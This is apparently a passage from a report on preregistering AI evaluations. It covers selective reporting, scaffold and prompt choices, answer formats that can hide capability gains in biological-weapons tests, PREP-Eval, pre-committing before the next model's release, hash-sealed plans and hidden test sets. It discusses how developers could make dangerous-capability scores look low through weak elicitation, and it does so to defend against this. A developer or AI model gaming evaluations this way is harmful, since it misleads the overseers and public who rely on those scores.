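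Online measures can also move in opposite directions. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) describes a two-week experiment at the online shop OTTO, which split its visitors among five versions of a recommender system. Versions with a higher offline score for finding relevant products got more clicks, but a smaller share of their visits ended in a purchase. Total sales still rose, so in this case clicks were a better indicator of sales than the purchase rate.

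Nubank's recommendation score has a different weakness. Gupta and colleagues explain that a company can raise it by passing difficult or angry customers to human staff and leaving the agent with the easy cases. Nubank also reported that the share of customers who solved their problem without human help rose by 29 points at the same time, so this probably did not happen with the card-delivery agent.

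A company can test this second link the same way as the first, by checking whether past changes that raised clicks also raised what it ultimately wants, such as the share of customers still satisfied a year later. It will have fewer results, because each one takes a year. The uncertainty also accumulates across the two links. If the evaluation predicts clicks with an R² of 0.6, clicks predict lasting satisfaction with an R² of 0.6, and the evaluation has no other connection with satisfaction, then it predicts satisfaction with an R² of only 0.36.

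## Registering AI evaluations in advance

A company can check its evaluation against years of past launches and still choose which scores to publish after seeing the results. In medicine, a public register of trials limits that freedom and has probably reduced selective reporting without ending it. Several researchers want something similar for AI evaluations. This is harder for AI because a tester can change dozens of settings and repeat the whole test in an afternoon.

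### The choices open to a tester

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists the choices researchers make when they study how language models behave. A researcher picks the model and its version, the wording of the instructions, the temperature, the maximum length of a reply, the number of retries after an error, the treatment of refusals, and the rule that turns free text into a score. Each option may be defensible, but twelve wordings, three models, four temperatures, three ways of handling refusals and two scoring rules make 864 possible experiments, and a paper typically reports only one.

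Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment testing language models for anchoring, the tendency to pull an estimate towards a number one has just seen. The versions differed in model family, system prompt, question and treatment of outliers, among other things. Some showed strong anchoring, some none and some the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that happened to agree and presented them as proof that the finding was robust.

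According to Vaccaro, ordinary benchmarks leave less room for this because their tasks and metrics are fixed. That is only partly true of the benchmarks in release reports. The choice of scaffold alone changed GPT-4's score on some SWE-bench tasks about tenfold, so a developer that registered only the benchmark's name could still change its score substantially by choosing a different scaffold.

### An invented entry

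Suppose the company with the customer-support agent registers its next evaluation before running it. The table shows a short entry and, for each line, a later change that a reader could detect by comparing the entry with the published result.

| What the entry fixes | Entry | A change it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Version 5 resolves more tickets correctly than version 4 | Claiming instead that version 5 is friendlier |
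| Tasks | 3,000 tickets drawn at random from those received in March | Dropping the billing tickets, where version 5 did badly |
| Model versions | The exact identifiers of both versions, as of 1 June | Testing a variant that customers will never use |
| Prompts and tools | The full instructions; both versions can search the help pages and look up orders | Giving only version 5 an extra tool |
| Number of runs | Three per ticket, reported as an average | Counting a ticket as resolved if any run succeeded |
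| Scoring | A named LLM judge with its full prompt; an empty reply counts as a failure | Changing the judge, or leaving out empty replies |
| Success threshold | A gain of at least 3 percentage points | Calling a gain of 1 point a success |
| Publication | Both scores by 31 July, whatever they are | Publishing nothing |

The line on runs matters because the way runs are counted can change the score substantially. If an agent has a 50 per cent chance of resolving each ticket, it will score 50 per cent on average. If a ticket counts as resolved when any of three runs succeeds, the score is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the same agent often succeeds on one run and fails on the next, on the same task under identical conditions. The Princeton researchers run every task five times.

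A provider can change the model behind a name without changing the name, so Vaccaro wants researchers to report the exact version and the date of access, and to disclose their pilot tests. A team can legitimately try 15 wordings of its instructions before registering, but the one it chose may have scored well by chance, and a reader who knows about the other 14 can allow for that.

Registering a measure fixes the choice in advance but does not make it a valid proxy, and the entry does not show whether the judge is a poor one. If it is, the company can keep every promise in the table and still publish a large gain that makes no difference to its customers.

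### PREP-Eval's plan and log of changes

The most detailed procedure is PREP-Eval, by Carro and colleagues. It divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. Before collecting any data, the evaluators deposit their plan in a repository that records the date. At the end of the evaluation, they add the final report and explain every departure from the plan.

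Evaluators can revise earlier decisions. If they find no suitable benchmark while designing the evaluation, for example, they may have to rethink its goals. A team that works in short cycles can pass quickly through the first three phases, register, collect comments and revise the plan before running anything. The team can make the plan public or show it only to a review board or another trusted party. Carro and colleagues prefer a public plan partly because it invites comments. Someone who has secretly finished the study can't easily accept a reviewer's request to change the design.

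Carro and colleagues apply the procedure to six cases, including a customer-service agent. Five are based on published studies and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases show that the form suits many kinds of evaluation, but they cannot show whether it reduces selective reporting, because no team had used it from the start.

PREP-Eval advises against its own use for purely exploratory work, evaluations on very short timelines, and routine evaluations with settled methods. A developer could easily put most of a release report in the last two groups, because the benchmarks are standard and the launch date is close. Yet a release report is where a developer can most easily run 26 benchmarks and publish the best five. A much lighter registration would deal with this. The developer could list the benchmarks it will report for its next model, with the settings for each, and then report all of them.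 That would take little time, since the developer has to choose the benchmarks and settings anyway.

### Results that would change the conclusion

Developers also test whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. A low score is the favourable result because it suggests that the model is safe to release. A developer can get a low score by testing half-heartedly, for instance by giving the model poor instructions or too few attempts. Registrations for these tests therefore have to specify how hard the testers will try to bring out the model's abilities.

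*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer should report about such tests. Under two of its criteria, the report should state what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would have proved the overall conclusion wrong, and whether the developer registered those conditions beforehand. For example, a developer might conclude that its model gives a novice no serious help with growing a virus, having said before the test that it would drop this conclusion if the model matched the average expert at troubleshooting laboratory work. Without such a statement, a developer that gets a high score can decide afterwards that the test was too easy to mean much.

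*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the standard with three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, including the one on what would have proved the conclusion wrong. The reports came out before the standard, so the developers could not have followed it, and later reports may do better.

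A single setting, the answer format, changed the outcome of one test in the comparison. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a model has to find faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one answer from a list, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran the version it recommends, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1 in this area, when it probably was.

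SecureBio published the recommended method after the o3 report, so OpenAI had not departed from it. But a developer that wanted to show no increase in danger would have had reason to prefer the easier format. If it had registered the format, readers would know that it made the choice before seeing the scores, but not that the easier format distinguished the two models poorly.

### Registering for the next model

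A dated plan is convincing only if the researcher could not have seen the results when writing it. Drug trials can meet this condition because the plan is registered before the patients take the drug. But once a language model is released, a researcher can try hundreds of settings, choose the one that gives the desired answer, and then register a plan that uses it.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering a study before the model it will use is released. The researcher works out the method on current models and registers it, along with a rule for which future models qualify. The researcher then runs the study on the first qualifying model released. Nobody outside that model's developer can have tuned the settings to it, because it was not available when the researcher registered.

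They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one, a model classified each of 100 peer reviews as written by a person or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before language models were widely available, so the right answer was that AI wrote none of them. In the other, a model compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and identified the day on which the person ate fewer calories. That was the second day in about half the pairs. A dishonest researcher would want to report that AI wrote many of the reviews, or that some treatment made people eat less on the second day.

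Thomas and colleagues ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a manipulation as successful if the model attributed at least 3 per cent of the reviews to AI, or picked the second day at least 53 per cent of the time. They then checked whether the same combination also succeeded on the next model released.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful manipulations | 23 | 44 |
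| Failed on the next model | 17 | 32 |
| Share blocked | 73.9% | 72.7% |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 53.5 to 87.5% | 58.2 to 83.7% |

They also followed their own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

Committing in advance blocked about 73 per cent of manipulations, but more than a quarter still got through. For the food diaries, low thresholds explain most of this. Across all the models and combinations, 24 per cent of the results (44 of 184) reached the required 53 per cent, so a researcher who picked a combination blindly would have succeeded nearly as often as one who searched first (27 per cent). Committing in advance therefore removed almost all of the benefit of searching. A conventional significance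 test would have required 59 per cent, which very few of the results reached. Searching still helped with the peer reviews, where only about 12 per cent of all results crossed the threshold, compared with 26 per cent of those that a researcher had already seen succeed. Some prompts evidently push different models in the same direction.

A researcher who used either of two strategies to choose the most promising combination still failed at least 60 per cent of the time. The protocol also did not hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues built a true difference into the food diaries, the next model detected it about as often as a second run on the same model did. The median wait was about ten days. Waiting for a newer model without registering would not have worked, because four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result with at least one combination.

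The protocol suits outsiders better than developers. A university group can register a test now and run it on the next model from OpenAI or Google. But OpenAI has its next model months before anyone else and can try the test on every version it trains. For the protocol to work for a developer's own scores, someone else would have to withhold the questions from the developer.

### What governments and institutes ask for

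In January 2026 the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary draft guidance on testing language models with benchmarks. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). According to the Princeton comment, the draft asks evaluators to define their objectives, share the details of the evaluation and qualify their claims. NIST has since issued a second draft, on studies of how much AI improves what people can do, and is taking comments until 22 February (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

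Government AI institutes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, issued joint guidance in July. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. If they adjust the test during the evaluation, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, which is similar to PREP-Eval's log of deviations. But an evaluator can write down a purpose in advance without publishing it, and readers then have only the evaluator's word for when it was written.

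European rules go further for the most powerful models. The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations of serious risks and to show that these are valid and reproducible. However, a developer can document the quality of an evaluation after seeing the results as well as before. In the United States, the White House said in August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. In *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, Wang (2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the starting date. Without those details, the public cannot hold developers to the framework, though the government may be able to do so in private.

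Some evaluators already preregister their work. Carro and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it uses preregistration to speed up its work while maintaining quality. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI conferences and journals did not require researchers to preregister.

### Systems that change every week

AI teams seldom know at the start what they will test. They try a prompt, look at the failures and try another, so a plan written in January may be useless by March. Some researchers who register their plans also find it stressful and say it makes projects longer, though on the whole they recommend it.

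Teams do not need to register this kind of work. Carro and colleagues suggest separating the tests that guide development from those that judge the finished system, and specifying both at the start. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, took a similar approach. The researchers used their early cases only to diagnose faults. Before the formal test, they fixed the dataset, the scoring rules and the stopping point, and limited the number of further changes to the system. They kept every failed attempt. After seeing the formal dataset, they could no longer tune the system on it and then present it as a fresh test.

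A plan can also contain decisions that depend on early results. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher has to write two rules before the pilot. If the model gets fewer than 20 per cent of the pilot questions right, the researcher will give it more context, and if it gets more than 90 per cent right, the researcher will switch to a harder set.

Some changes will still be unforeseen, and a register allows them if the evaluator reports them. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what medical chatbots leave out of their advice, lists its registered tests beside the ones its researchers ran. The researchers had planned to exclude empty replies, but in the published analysis they gave GPT-5.2's empty replies a score of 4 for omissions, which made the model look worse and favoured the study's hypothesis. Under the registered rule, five of the six models met the test for harmful omissions and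 GPT-5.2 did not (P = 0.08). The researchers also disclose that they never checked one of their scoring methods against doctors' judgements, as they had planned to do. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but without the comparison readers would have had no reason to ask about them.

### Secret plans and leaked questions

Rivals could learn from a public registry entry what a company is about to launch. The entry could also spoil the test if it included the questions, because they would end up in training data. In weapons tests, the questions may be dangerous to publish.

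A developer can prove that it had a plan by a certain date without revealing the plan at the time. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. If the developer publishes the string in June and the plan in August, anyone can hash the plan and check that the two strings match. If the plan is short, the developer should add some random text before hashing it, because a rival could otherwise hash a few thousand likely plans and look for a match.

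*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) uses several of these precautions. Its plan was frozen in a dated record at 09:16 UTC on 26 October 2026, and the test questions stayed sealed until after that. The paper also gives the hash of the analysis report, so readers can tell whether anyone has edited the report since.

A developer could abuse sealed plans by sealing 20 different ones and later opening only the one that worked. If the new version is no better than the old one, 20 independent tests have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false success. To prevent this, the register has to show how many plans each developer has filed and open all of them after a set period. Existing registers for academic studies offer partial protection. Thomas and colleagues mention one that blocks nearly identical entries and another that makes every plan public after an embargo.

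If a plan has to stay secret permanently, an independent body can read it in place of the public. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of their reports, give those details to a third party such as an AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that party. For private benchmarks, Reed and colleagues suggest printing one sample question, so that readers can see roughly what the test covers and how hard it is while the other questions stay private.

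### Running first and registering later

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubted that registration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds". A tester can run everything, find out what works and then write a plan that predicts it. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes registration more necessary, because the expense of recruiting people no longer discourages anyone from trying another version. Reviews of published medical studies have the same problem, since a reviewer can reanalyse the studies endlessly, but many researchers still endorse registering such reviews.

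Vaccaro's argument explains why registration would be useful, but not how to stop people from cheating. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026), a study of European survey data, illustrates the difficulty. Its author recorded an analysis plan about six minutes before the first draft of the results. The author declined to call the plan a preregistration because the times came from the author's own computer and the gap was short enough that the analysis could have been done before the plan was recorded.

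An outside timestamp would have shown when the plan existed, but not whether the results already existed by then. A sponsor would find it hard to run a drug trial in secret because a trial leaves traces in many places, such as the hospital that treats the patients and the committee that approves the study, but a developer can run a benchmark on its own computers and delete the record.

Testing on data the developer does not have is the stronger safeguard. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that scores AI models on data their developers cannot see. It starts with models that interpret images and video, in genomics, quantum science and public safety (PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks and datasets. Because NIST holds the data and calculates the scores, a developer cannot try out settings on the real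 questions beforehand. However, taking part is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad score can stay away.

Outsiders cannot check hidden questions for the kind of faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. A reasonable compromise is a hybrid benchmark, whose creators publish some of the tasks so that anyone can judge whether they are fair. An independent body keeps the rest private and uses them for the official test. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public ones, deliberately or not.

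The independent body also has to limit the number of attempts. If a developer can submit 27 variants and withdraw 26, as Meta could on Chatbot Arena, it can publish a lucky score without seeing the questions. Either registering one variant before the test or publishing every score would solve this problem.

### Whether anyone checks

Outcome switching is still common in registered clinical trials, and Goldacre's team needed up to seven hours to compare one trial with its plan. No one is obviously responsible for doing the same check on a chatbot's evaluation.

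Part of the answer is to make registered plans easier to compare with final reports. In the template by Thomas and colleagues, researchers state the exact quantity they will calculate, as a formula, and a rule precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a new model qualifies. If the plan and the report use the same fields, software can flag most of the differences. Evaluators can also make the comparison themselves, as the *IatroBench* researchers did. Reuel and colleagues' cards for describing evaluations include a question about whether the people who built an evaluation had registered a public, dated plan before they built it.

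Registration also needs someone to insist on it. Clinical registration took hold when the leading journals refused to publish unregistered trials. Vaccaro proposes a milder approach, in which AI conferences and journals would encourage or require preregistration and funders would consider making it a condition of grants. This would affect academic research but do little about release reports, because developers publish those themselves. Large customers, regulators and the organisations that run leaderboards have the most influence over developers. A hospital or a ministry could refuse to consider scores from evaluations that the seller had not registered, and Carro and colleagues suggest that PREP-Eval could form part of an evaluation contract.

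*What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026) tested whether a small AI system learns better when each of its parts can see only its own share of the input. An earlier study had found a large advantage but formally failed, because one median accuracy was 0.6988 and the plan required 0.70. Few people would have called that a failure if the threshold had not been set in advance.

Marincat trained 60 systems for the new study. An outside archive took snapshots of the plan, the code and the decision rules before training began. Nobody was supposed to see results until all 60 systems had finished, so that early results could not influence the rest of the study. But the software evaluated each system as soon as it was ready, so Marincat had seen the outcomes before correcting an error in one of the study's files and issuing the final verdict. Some records that would have helped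 outsiders check what happened are also missing.

The main finding probably still holds. The restricted systems did better in all 12 matched comparisons, with a median advantage of about 85 percentage points, and the correction changed only the denominator of a secondary measure. Marincat reports making no scientific changes in response to the early results. Readers can take the breach into account because the plan contained the embargo and the paper discloses the breach. Without that disclosure, the archive's snapshots would not have revealed it, because they recorded the plan and not what the software did afterwards. An embargo is more secure if someone else holds the test questions until the last system is finished.

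### Registering the evidence for a measure

A register can make poor proxies easier to spot if its entries include how each metric relates to the outcome of interest. The network of government institutes asks evaluators to document whether a benchmark measures the thing they care about, is merely related to it, or predicts a real outcome. It also warns that automatic grading can draw evaluators towards whatever is easy to score by machine. A registration form could require the same documentation. The support-agent company would have to state how well its judge's grades had predicted solved problems in earlier A/B tests, or say that it had never checked. Outsiders could then object to the judge before the test, as reviewers can with a registered report.

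The company could also register the A/B test that follows. In its entry, it would state the gains it expects in the judge's grades and in solved problems, and it would later add the actual results. After a few dozen entries, anyone could calculate whether gains in the grades predict gains in solved problems. Outsiders can rarely do this now, because companies choose which comparisons to publish and have little reason to report that an evaluation failed to predict anything. The company could also use the entry to commit to random audits of the changes it ships without an A/B test. Otherwise, it might be tempted to drop those audits once the evaluation seemed to be working.
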